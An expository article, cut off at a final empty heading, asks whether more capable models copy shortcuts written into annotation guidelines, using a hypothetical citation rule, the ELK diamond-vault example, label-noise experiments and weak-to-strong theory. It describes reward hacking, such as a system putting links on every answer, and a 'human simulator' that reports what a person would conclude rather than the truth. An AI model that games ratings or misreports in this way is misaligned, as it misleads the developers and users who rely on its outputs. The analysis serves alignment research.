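# Do more capable models learn the shortcuts written into annotation guidelines?

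## From a written rule to a trained judge

Developers train and test AI systems on labels, which are judgments attached to examples, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a post is hateful, or which of two replies is better. People supply many of these labels, usually by following an annotation guideline, a set of written instructions, including examples, on how to decide. The target is what developers want the labels to record. Judging the target directly is often slow, and people often disagree about it, so guideline writers tend to substitute something easier to check.

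The easier check usually gives the same answer as the target. When the two differ, a model trained on the labels may learn the easier check or what the check stood for. It isn't obvious which one a more capable model is more likely to learn, because it better understands both what the developers wanted and what the labelers actually did.

### A rule about citations

A hypothetical company wants its question-answering system to give true answers. Checking whether an answer is true takes research, so the company gives its labelers a one-line guideline: mark an answer "well supported" if it cites a source. This is a labeling shortcut, a simplified rule that usually matches the target but differs from it in identifiable cases. The labelers apply it to 1,000 answers without error.

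| | Cites a source (marked "well supported") | Cites nothing (marked "not well supported") |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 500 | 80 |
| False answer | 120 | 300 |

In 800 cases the mark is what the company would have wanted. The other 200 are conflict cases, where the shortcut and the target give different answers. Of these, 120 are false claims with a link, which might include the claim that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, with a link to a travel blog. The other 80 are true claims without a link. One could be that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level.

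The company now trains a reward model, which learns from the preferences of people or other models how to score outputs, so that its scores can be used to train another model. (Most reward models learn from comparisons between two answers; this example uses yes/no marks to keep the arithmetic simple.) Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the marks. Looking for a citation predicts all 1,000 marks, while looking for truth predicts only 800. The shortcut therefore fits the labels better, and a reward model that learns to track truth must do so despite 200 examples that contradict it. If the training data had contained no conflict cases, both hypotheses would have fitted the marks equally well, and the company could only have found out which one the model had learned by testing it on new conflict cases whose truth somebody had checked.

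Then the company trains its answering system to earn higher scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with citations, the easiest way for the system to raise its score is to put a link on everything.

The company could also replace the reward model with a judge model, a language model that grades outputs, often against a written rubric. The citation line can then go directly into the judge's prompt, so the judge receives the rule as text instead of learning it from examples.

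Real guidelines are more careful than this one, but the substitution does happen in practice. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. They asked labelers to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge, and did not require them to research whether the answer was accurate, because that "would have been difficult and subjective". The common-knowledge clause covers the boiling water example, and labelers also rated how trustworthy the references were, which should catch many travel blogs. But a false claim can still pass if a convincing page backs it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards models for cherry-picking references that labelers will find convincing, and they expect more capable models to make this worse. In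 one failure they selected as an example, the system drew on an unreliable source and answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

Labels can also reflect a shortcut that nobody wrote down. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from search-equipped models, with no guideline beyond choosing the better one. Votes favored answers with more citations. In a subsample of roughly 800 conversations, where a language model checked each citation against its page, supporting citations were associated with winning (a coefficient of 0.285), and irrelevant ones almost as strongly (0.273). These are correlations, and they depend on who votes. In *SciArena* (2025), where the questions concern scientific literature, voters clearly preferred citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*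 (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of those comparisons, made by 102 researchers with access to the sources. With length and content held fixed, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8.

### Why guideline writers simplify

Money and time are the obvious reasons. Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, and the project collected around 21,500 of them, or roughly 3,600 hours of work even without independent fact-checking. Long guidelines also take time to write. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) reports that the ACE 2002 guidelines for labeling relations between entities mentioned in text took more than a year to produce, and that crowd workers on small paid tasks won't read long instructions.

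The wish for labelers to agree is a less obvious reason, but it probably shapes the rules more. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which several people label the same documents, the project measures how often they agree, and the guideline's writers revise it to remove ambiguity and improve consistency. In *OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006), two people labeled the senses of a word in 50 sentences, and if they agreed less than 90% of the time, a linguist revised the list of senses. The project started from a dictionary with 22 senses of "drive" and merged some of them, so that one entry covers driving a truck, driving someone to school and a truck that drives well. Labelers became at least three times as productive.

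Merging senses makes the target coarser without making the labels wrong, but other simplifications do produce wrong labels. In *RouterWorld* (2026), people checking an automated judge marked a model's answer correct if it matched the answer stored in the dataset, without verifying the stored answer. This rule is quick to apply and nearly unambiguous, but it creates a conflict case wherever the stored answer is wrong. Under the same guideline, labelers skipped items they couldn't judge with confidence, so some of the hardest cases never got a label.

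### Agreement between labelers is not correctness

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for a labeling project. Descriptive annotation surveys what labelers themselves believe, including where they disagree. Prescriptive annotation has labelers apply one belief spelled out in the guideline, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the guideline or that the guideline was inadequate.

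In an experiment designed to show the contrast, 60 people in three groups of 20 labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The group with a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time, and the group with a detailed guideline agreed 93.7% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.20, 0.15 and 0.78 respectively.

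So a detailed guideline can get people to agree where a bare definition may not. But agreement could have been just as high if the guideline had contained a clear but mistaken rule. The citation line would produce even higher agreement than 93.7%, since anyone can see whether an answer has a link in it. Although disagreement under a prescriptive guideline is evidence of a problem, agreement is not evidence that the guideline is right. Röttger and colleagues call agreement a useful but noisy measure of quality, and they add that outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which provides a different safeguard.

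Aroyo and Welty go further and argue that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without raising quality. They cite an ACE 2002 rule that "geographic relations are assumed to be static". Under this rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as locating her in the capital, though on one clear reading she has just left. The example holds even if one rejects their view that truth outside mathematics is relative and tied to consensus. Such errors are hard to find because annotation errors are usually detected through disagreement, and here the annotators agree. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008), in *OntoNotes*, noted that nobody had yet tried to detect automatically the items on which annotators agree but are wrong, and used a word-sense program to pick out likely cases.

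The problem is different for descriptive data. A Search Arena vote correctly records what a user preferred, even if the citations were irrelevant, but it becomes a wrong label when someone uses it as a measure of accuracy.

### Where wrong labels come from

A label can be wrong because the rule behind it is wrong, as at the invented company, where labelers did exactly as they were told. Such errors are systematic, meaning that anyone who knows the rule can predict them from the answer's text. Random errors have no such pattern, so a model can't learn a general rule from them.

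A label can also be wrong because the labeler misapplied a good rule, for example by overlooking a citation in a footnote. Many of these mistakes are random, but some are predictable. Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), in *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, took 42,611 audited ratings of search results for music, video and apps, and trained a program to predict which ones were wrong. Its area under the ROC curve was between 0.65 and 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of the predictive signals were properties of the search, such as how common the query was. Others were the labeler's recent error rate and the time spent on the item. A reward model never receives these last two, so it could presumably learn less of this error than the scores suggest.

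They counted a rating as mistaken if an expert auditor judged that it violated the guideline, which the auditors had helped to develop. That is a sensible way to manage labelers, but it cannot detect a wrong rule. Auditors using the same definition at the invented company would find no errors, even though 200 labels in 1,000 were wrong.

The guideline's examples can also mislead labelers. Suppose the company illustrates its rule with four answers, each ending in a link to Wikipedia. Labelers may start looking for a Wikipedia link at the end and mark down an answer that cites a court ruling in mid-sentence. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was collected and that predicts the label without anyone doing the task. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues call an artifact "instruction bias" when it comes from the guideline or its examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022),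 they found it in most of the 14 language datasets they examined.

### What "more capable" can mean

Studies of this question compare weaker models with stronger ones, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

- **More parameters.** The model has more adjustable numbers inside it. Parmar and colleagues compared a version of the language model T5 that has 220 million parameters with one that has 770 million.
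- **More pretraining.** The model has spent more computation learning from general data before it meets any of the labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared models from the GPT-4 family whose computation differed by many orders of magnitude. Parameters and pretraining usually grow together within a family, which makes their effects hard to separate.
- **Better prediction of what labelers say.** This is what "accuracy" normally means for a reward model: the share of unseen comparisons on which it picks the answer the labelers picked.

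The last meaning of capability is the misleading one. In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by roughly 0.4%, with a noisier trend. Both figures measure how well the model matches the labelers. At the invented company, a reward model with a perfect score would rate all 120 false answers with citations as well supported. If capability means predicting labels, then more capable models copy the labelers' systematic errors by definition.

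*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also uses the term "weak supervisor" for a less capable source of labels (a small model in most of the study) and "strong student" for the more capable model trained on those labels. Weak-to-strong generalization happens when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

### Measuring imitation

Suppose two models have learned from labels like those in the earlier example, where the labeler got 800 of 1,000 items right. The simplest measure of imitation, how often a model gives the labeler's answer, can be badly misleading.

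| | Matches labeler where labeler is right (of 800) | Matches labeler where labeler is wrong (of 200) | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 760 | 40 | 80% | 92% |
| Model B | 640 | 160 | 80% | 68% |

Both models agree with the labeler on 80% of the 1,000 items. Model A is right on 760 items where it agreed with a correct label and 160 where it departed from a wrong one, for a total of 920. Model B is right on 640 and 40 such items, for a total of 680. A is more accurate than the labeler, while B repeats most of the labeler's mistakes and adds 160 of its own.

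Performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses this as the student's gain over its supervisor, divided by the gain it would have made if trained on correct labels. If both models would have reached 95% accuracy when trained on correct labels, A's PGR is 12/15, or 0.8, and B's is −0.8. PGR measures accuracy, though, and a student can have a low PGR for reasons unrelated to copying.

Error agreement, the share of the labeler's wrong answers that the model repeats, measures copying directly. A scores 20% and B scores 80%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports agreement separately for items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong.

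When questions are yes/no, error agreement can't distinguish copying the labeler from simply being wrong. Only one wrong answer exists, so error agreement is just the model's error rate on the items the labeler got wrong. A model that never saw the labels and errs at random on 30% of all items has an error agreement of 30%. If it improves until it errs on 10%, its error agreement drops to 10%, though it never imitated the labeler. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* converted all 22 of its language datasets to yes/no questions, so a decline in error agreement there as models get larger could come from less copying or just from better models.

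A partial remedy is to compare the model's error rate on items the labeler got wrong with its error rate on items the labeler got right. These rates are 20% and 5% for A and 80% and 20% for B, so both models err four times as often where the labeler erred. This doesn't establish copying, since the items the labeler got wrong may be hard for everybody. A cleaner comparison is with the same model trained on correct labels, which PGR requires anyway. If that version gets 10% of the labeler's missed items wrong and the version trained on the labeler's labels gets 20% wrong, the labels account for the extra 10 points.

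Another approach corrects for chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out a measure called error consistency, which comes from work comparing image classifiers with people. Let c_obs be the share of items on which two parties are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share one would expect if their errors were independent:

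c_exp = acc₁ × acc₂ + (1 − acc₁) × (1 − acc₂)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For A and the labeler, c_exp is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.752, which gives k = 0.19. For B it is 0.608, which gives k = 0.49. So k separates two models that raw agreement could not. However, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that k can cover its whole range only when the two accuracies are equal. A's maximum k is 0.52, which it would reach if all 80 of its errors fell on items the labeler had missed. B's maximum is 0.69. A low k can therefore reflect a gap in accuracy as well as independent errors, so it should be read alongside both accuracies.

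Questions with many possible answers are more informative because two parties can both be wrong in different ways. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared people and vision models on distorted pictures from 16 categories. Alongside error consistency, they report misclassification agreement, which measures how often two parties choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. If both mistake a picture of a bear for a chair, that is far better evidence of a shared habit than two wrong answers to a yes/no question. Xu and colleagues found the measure less informative on undistorted pictures because there were very few errors to compare.

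## Arguments that better learners copy their labelers, and the replies

The argument that more capable models will copy labeling shortcuts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels record what a person with a guideline and limited time answers, which sometimes differs from the target.
2. Training rewards a model for matching the labels.
3. A more capable model is better at predicting what the labeler will answer.
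4. So in conflict cases, a more capable model is more likely to give the labeler's answer than the correct one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known version of this argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so whatever best predicts their answers must also predict their errors. He calls this a fact about the environment, not the learner, which would mean that a better learning algorithm doesn't help. He also argues that an AI that perfectly maximized such ratings would kill the raters, but the claim about prediction doesn't depend on that.

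*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects eight team members' views on the list. One mostly agreed with item 20 but found it misleading, because a major hope is to have an oversight process that is smarter than the model and whose errors the model can't easily exploit. Another accepted the literal claim and was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. Smarter oversight would help with mistakes labelers make through ignorance, but it would help less with the citation rule, because a brilliant labeler who follows that rule produces the same 200 wrong labels as anyone else.

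### Two models with the same answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, make the argument more precise. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what will happen after a sequence of actions and what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. To train the reporter, people watch the video and supply the answers.

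Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the predictor has detected the swap, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

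If the training set contains only scenes that people can judge correctly, it has no conflict cases, so both reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces), however many labels there are. Which reporter the training finds then depends on something other than the labels, such as which one is simpler or takes less computation.

When the human simulator and the direct translator otherwise fit the labels equally well, a single wrong label is enough to favor the simulator. If a person misjudges a scene in a predictable way, the simulator predicts the misjudgment, and training penalizes the direct translator for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues conclude that avoiding this in principle "requires zero systematic error".

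"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't claim that training will produce the human simulator. It looks for a training procedure that works in the worst case, and rejects any procedure for which it can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely. It even says it is plausible on its face that direct translation is the most natural way for a model to answer. The paper therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the numbered argument does. Systematically wrong labels push a model toward copying its labelers, but training on correct labels could produce either the human simulator or direct translation.

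Better-informed labelers solve the problem only partly. Christiano and colleagues consider having the vault's operator supply the answers, since the operator knows about tricks that an onlooker would miss. A reporter that simulates the onlooker would then score worse. But a reporter that simulates a more careful person, one who checks for every trick a human could think of, would fit the new labels perfectly and still miss tricks that no human understands. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with a different remedy, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

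These worst cases are harder than most labeling shortcuts because nobody can label a trick that no human understands. A fact-checker can usually tell when an answer that includes a link is false. If the company paid for fact-checking, a model that simulated the fact-checkers would be much better than one that simulated the citation rule.

The vault example also gives some support to the premise about capability. A predictor that models a world with people in it already needs a good model of how people behave, and Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor could reuse that model. A language model is in a similar position because it has learned from much text in which people judge things, often badly.

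### How many wrong labels it takes

The most obvious reply to the premise that training rewards matching the labels is that training sets are finite and developers stop training before a model fits every label. Christiano and colleagues accept a version of this reply. If a training method favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still favor it with some small number of errors. For example, if 10,000 labels were enough to train the direct translator, the method could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

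A guideline can easily overcome a margin like that. Suppose the company's reward model starts with odds of a million to one that the marks track truth and not citations, and that under either hypothesis one mark in ten is a random slip. When both hypotheses predict the same mark, the odds don't change. In a conflict case, the mark the labelers gave has a probability of 0.9 under the citation hypothesis and 0.1 under the truth hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule the odds shift toward citations by a factor of nine. The company's data contain 200 conflict cases. After six of them, the odds favor truth by less than two to one, and after the seventh they favor citations by almost five to one.

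Neural networks don't update by Bayes' rule, and a short training run might leave most of the starting preference in place. But developers usually decide when to stop by checking the model against labels held back from training, and if those labels came from the same guideline, the model that has learned the shortcut scores best. Stopping early keeps the model from adopting the shortcut only if the developer has some correct labels for cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or happens to stop at the right time.

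The Bayesian picture also suggests why a stronger learner might fail to copy a weaker one. Even if a strong model has every hypothesis the weak model has, plus more, it won't necessarily learn to imitate the weak model, however many labels it sees. Suppose a weak model gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin, that it always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If it chooses between them afresh for each label, its labels will be a random mix of heads and tails. A student with only the same two hypotheses can't reproduce that mix, because one label of each kind refutes both. It would need a further hypothesis, that the coin is fair. Imitating a weaker system can therefore take extra capability, just as a computer must be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully.

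A student that can't predict its teacher's errors may do better than the teacher. For example, someone who learns from a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But as the student becomes more capable relative to the teacher and sees more labels, it should at some point become able to predict the errors too. If so, copying could first fall and later rise as capability increases, and an experiment on a narrow range of models might show only the fall or only the rise.

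The citation rule offers little of this protection because it is a single consistent hypothesis rather than a blend of several, and even a small language model can represent it.

One proposed repair is to treat labels as weaker evidence than direct observations. The learner shifts its odds by a smaller factor for each label than it would if it counted the label in full, and the factors keep shrinking so that their combined effect never exceeds a fixed limit. Shrinking them all by a constant amount would only delay the copying. If the company capped the total shift at a factor of 1,000, the reward model in the example would still favor truth by 1,000 to one after any number of conflict cases. Choosing the cap is difficult because it means deciding in advance how far to trust the labelers, and a low cap also limits what the model can learn from correct labels. The repair is so far a mathematical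 sketch and has not been tested.

Christiano and colleagues suggest more practical measures. A developer could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that it is worse than an alternative, train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong, and relabel or discard the few examples that influence the model unusually strongly. These measures should work best on rare mistakes. Labelers who apply a clear guideline are confident in conflict cases too, and when a fifth of the labels are wrong for the same reason, those labels are unlikely to stand out. The critic looks more promising here, provided that labelers may act on its objections even when this means departing from the guideline.

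### Random errors and systematic ones

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue between Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to end in disaster, and Simplicia, who isn't convinced. Doomimir argues that because raters make mistakes, training pushes a network toward modeling the process that assigns rewards. Simplicia finds this plausible "as philosophy" but can't reconcile it with evidence that neural networks tolerate enormous numbers of wrong labels. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make a model slightly worse.

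*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested networks on correctly labeled image datasets to which copies of the images with random labels had been added. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a convolutional network still identified 91% of test digits correctly after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of object, the best network exceeded 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

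Some arithmetic helps explain the result. With 20 random labels for each clean one, an image of a 3 gets 21 labels on average. The clean label and about two of the random ones are "3", for a total of about three, while each of the other nine digits gets about two. A network that learns these proportions and outputs the most common label will be right, even though most of the labels it was trained on were wrong.

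Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured errors, making some wrong digits more common than others. Performance hardly changed as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong one. When the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one, accuracy dropped to roughly 50%, about what one would expect from a tie.

People who side with Simplicia argue that labeling a digit wrongly much of the time is already a regular, easily described error, and that the networks in this experiment didn't copy it. Those who side with MIRI reply that the test counted only each network's top guess, which hides any error that labelers make less often than they give the correct label. They think the experiment supports item 20, because the networks followed whichever label was most common. But accuracy also fell somewhat as noise increased, even while the correct label was still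 the most common, which this account doesn't explain. A shortage of data probably explains part of the decline, since the convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% on MNIST with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

This experiment differs from the citation rule in which items get wrong labels. In Rolnick and colleagues' data, the chance of a wrong label could depend on which digit an image showed, but not on anything else about the image. All 3s were equally likely to be mislabeled, so the network couldn't use any other feature of a 3 to predict whether its label was wrong.

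The company's data look equally harmless when sorted only by truth. Labelers marked 86% of the true answers "well supported" and 71% of the false answers "not well supported", so the correct mark is the most common one in both groups. But a reward model can also detect whether an answer has a link. Labelers marked every false answer with a link incorrectly, so labeling more of them would only add wrong marks. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) makes the general point in its title that the effect of errors depends on how they are distributed over the features of the inputs, not just on how many there are.

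Rolnick and colleagues report that larger networks tended to be more robust to random label errors, but this may not hold for systematic errors. At 100 random labels per clean one, the simplest network got about 40% of digits right, against 91% for the convolutional network, although these differ in design as well as size. Random errors leave only one pattern in the labels, so a better network is better at finding that pattern. Systematic errors add a second pattern, and being good at finding patterns doesn't determine which one a network will follow.

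### When the target is easier to find

The best reason to doubt the conclusion is probably that a pretrained model has already learned a lot before it sees any labels. If it can already tell true claims from false ones, a few labels may be enough to bring that ability out, while it would still have to learn the labelers' errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger students tended to repeat fewer of their supervisors' errors, which fits this explanation, though better models make fewer errors anyway.

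This explanation applies only if the model has already learned something close to the target and the errors are harder to learn than the target. A weak model's mistakes on a hard question may well be difficult to predict. But it is easy to tell whether an answer contains a link, and for many claims it is far easier than telling whether the answer is true.

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia makes an optimistic point using an agent trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right edge of the level. The agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make it go for the coin. A few conflict cases can therefore determine what a model learns, which helps when those cases carry the correct reward. Under a mistaken guideline they carry the wrong reward, and could be just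 as influential.

A capable model might also work out what a guideline was for. Lang and Forré (2025) study a formal version of this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rating videos of it. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. Their approval, taken at face value, rewards hovering in front of the ball. But a learner that knows the raters believed they were seeing a grasp can infer that they value grasping.

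In their model, each feature of a behavior has a value to the person rating it. The rating is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the person believes the feature is present. The behavior's true worth is the sum of the same values for the features that are actually present. So if a learner knows the ratings and the beliefs, it can try to solve for the values and then apply them to the actual features.

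We can't always infer what labelers value from their ratings, even if we know what they believe. Suppose labelers believe an answer is true exactly when it links to a source, and they rate answers with links 1 and all others 0. These ratings establish only that the value of truth and the value of citations add up to 1. Labelers who care only about truth would give the same ratings as labelers who care only about links. One more rating could settle the question. If a labeler recognizes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and rates that answer 1 although it has no link, then truth is worth 1 and citations are worth 0. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the combinations of features that people believe they see linearly span all the combinations that can occur.

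A strict guideline removes these informative cases because it forbids labelers from rewarding the boiling-water answer. The reasons for the rule would have to come from elsewhere, such as a preamble that explains them or the model's general knowledge of why people ask for citations.

Even a model that fully understood the rule's purpose might not act on it, because in ordinary training it would still earn the best score by predicting the labeler's answer. The third premise could therefore be true and the conclusion could still hold. To use the model's understanding, a developer would have to ask for it separately, for instance by having the model predict both what a labeler would mark and what is true. The model might then predict that flattery raises a rating without making the answer better. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to help represent what evaluators believe,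 but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether this works.

Some alignment researchers have also heard from people who train models on human feedback that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more. These anecdotes are weak evidence because they include no model names, measurements or descriptions of the mistakes. They also concern models trained to earn high ratings. Larger models of this kind could be better at finding flaws in a reward model even if larger reward models were no more likely to learn labeling shortcuts.

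### A rule written in words

Most of these arguments are about human error in general. A shortcut in an annotation guideline has two properties that might make it easier to copy than other errors, but the arguments above don't establish that it is.

One argument is that the rule is short. A model that can already tell which answers are true and which have links could reproduce the company's 1,000 marks in two ways. If it relies on truth, it also has to store which 200 marks are exceptions, and listing them takes about 717 bits because there are so many ways to pick 200 items out of 1,000. If it relies on links, it only has to store the phrase "cites a source", which takes 112 bits at eight bits per character. If the 200 errors were random, no such phrase would exist, and the model could reproduce them only by memorizing them. Training doesn't literally search for the shortest description,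 but to the extent that it favors simple patterns, it should favor a rule that someone wrote down in one line.

The other property is that a pretrained model may have read the rule. Projects publish guidelines alongside their datasets, and people discuss them online. A model that has read a guideline might need only a few labels to recognize which rule produced them, much as it might need only a few to recognize that they are about truth. But the guidelines and discussions could also include the reasons for the rule, or complaints about the cases it gets wrong, which could help the model find the target.

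If this is right, the effect of scale should depend on the rule. Models of every size can learn to look for a link, so a larger model has no advantage in copying that shortcut, and it might rely on the shortcut somewhat less because it can better tell which answers are true. But if a guideline has forty pages of special cases, a small model might learn only the general idea, which could be closer to the target than the guideline itself, while a larger model could also learn the special cases, including the mistaken ones.

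## What the mathematics says a student inherits

In a simple enough setting, one can calculate exactly how much of a labeler's error a student inherits. Most theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalization uses a student that predicts a number, such as a quality score, from a weighted sum of features of its input. Training picks the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the labels. A more capable student has more features or better ones. Fine-tuning only the last layer of a pretrained network fits this description.

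### The part of an error that gets through

Let f be the target, g the labels, and e = g − f the labeler's error. Each assigns a number to every input, so we can treat them as vectors in a high-dimensional space. The squared length ‖e‖² is the average of e² over all inputs, which is the labeler's mean squared error, or risk. Two functions are at right angles when their product averages to zero.

With unlimited labels, the student learns whichever function it can build from its features that comes closest to g. Geometrically, this is the projection of g onto the space of functions the student can represent. If P stands for that projection, the student learns Pg = Pf + Pe, so its own error is

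Pf + Pe − f = Pe − (I − P)f

Here (I − P)f is the part of the target that the student can't represent. Since Pe lies inside the student's space and (I − P)f is at right angles to it, Pythagoras' theorem gives the student's risk:

R = ‖(I − P)f‖² + ‖Pe‖²

Li and Cai (2026) prove this identity and a more general version in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. The student would have risk ‖(I − P)f‖² even with perfect labels. The labeler's error adds ‖Pe‖², which comes from the part of that error the student can represent, and the student does not inherit the rest.

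Suppose labelers score answers. Let q measure obvious quality, such as whether the answer addresses the question, let s measure subtle quality, such as whether a calculation is right, and let l measure length. These features are uncorrelated, and each has an average square of 1. The correct score is f = 2q + s. The labelers work quickly, miss subtle quality and reward length, so they give g = 2q + l. Their error is l − s, and their risk is 1 + 1 = 2.

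| Student's features | What it learns | Risk from what it can't represent | Risk from inherited error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 2q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| q and s | 2q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| q, s and l | 2q + l | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The students without the length feature beat the labelers because they can't represent the labelers' taste for long answers. The student with q and s could represent the target perfectly, but it puts no weight on s because the labels contain no trace of it. The student with all three features copies the labelers exactly. (If longer answers also tended to be better, even a student without the length feature would inherit part of the error through q.)

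When more capability gives a student a new feature at right angles to its old ones, the risk therefore falls by the square of the target's weight on that feature and rises by the square of the labelers' error on it. The feature helps if the target's weight is larger in size than the labelers' error. The correct score doesn't depend on length, so giving these students the length feature can only raise their risk.

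PGR can be misleading here. If we calculate it from risk instead of accuracy, the three students score 1, 0.5 and 0. The least capable student gets a perfect score because correct labels wouldn't have improved it.

If the labelers also make random slips that add independent noise with variance σ² to each label, a student with d features and n labels inherits an additional risk of roughly σ²d/n. With three features and σ² = 1, that is 0.03 for 100 labels and 0.0003 for 10,000. The inherited risk of 2 from the labelers' systematic error, however, stays the same no matter how many labels they supply.

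When a weak model supplies the labels, even its chance errors become systematic. A model trained on too few examples will have some weights that are wrong by accident, but it repeats the resulting mistake whenever it gets the same input, so the mistake looks like any other rule to a student trained on its labels.

### Which results need the assumptions

The copying in the last row of the table doesn't require a linear student. Any model that can represent g will learn it if training finds the best possible fit to unlimited labels, because every other function fits worse. The same is true for the loss functions commonly used for yes/no labels, except that the model learns how often labelers answer yes to each input. The citation rule reproduces all the hypothetical company's marks, so a reward model that can detect links, sees enough answers and trains to completion will learn to give those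 marks. This conclusion depends on having enough labels and training to completion, and most explanations of weak-to-strong generalization relax one of these conditions.

The split into two terms holds less generally, because it requires squared loss and a student that projects the labels. But many training methods used in practice also shrink the student's weights toward zero, as ridge regression does by penalizing large weights. For such learners, Li and Cai add a third term, which accounts for how the shrinkage interacts with the labeler's error.

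For example, suppose the target is 2q and the student halves every label. On correct labels it learns q, with a risk of 1. If the labelers exaggerate and give 3q, it learns 1.5q, with a risk of only 0.25, so their mistake helps. The two-term formula would give a risk of 1.25, which would wrongly make the student look worse than the labelers, whose risk is 1.

Even the general version assumes one linear training procedure with fixed settings. It only approximates fine-tuning of a whole network, and Li and Cai tested their results only on synthetic data.

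### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate a student's improvement to its misfit, the average squared difference between its predictions and its supervisor's labels. They prove that

student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit

The proof is geometric. Training takes the student to the point nearest to the labels within the set of functions it can learn. The theorem assumes that the target is in this set and that the set is convex, meaning it contains every blend of any two of its members. A small step from the student toward the target therefore stays in the set, and it can't bring the student closer to the labels because the student is already at the nearest point. So the directions from the student to the target and from the student to the labels are at least 90 degrees apart.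 By the law of cosines, the squared distance from the labels to the target is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges into the inequality.

In the scoring example, the student with q and s has a misfit of 1, and its risk is 1 lower than the labelers'. The student with all three features has no misfit and does not improve on the labelers. A reward model that reproduces every citation mark has no misfit either, so the theorem guarantees only that it will be no worse than the labelers.

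A developer can measure misfit without correct labels, but a student might also disagree with its labels because it is too limited to learn them. If the labels were perfect, the student with only q would still have a misfit of 1 and would be worse than the labelers by that amount. The assumption that the student can represent the target rules this case out, but a developer can't tell from misfit alone whether the assumption holds.

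Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite data and students that can only approximate the target. The finite-data error term in the bound shrinks inversely with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the improvement closely matched the misfit. When data were scarce, they found that a less expressive model could learn the better representation, which made it the "strong" model for their purposes.

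### Limits on copying

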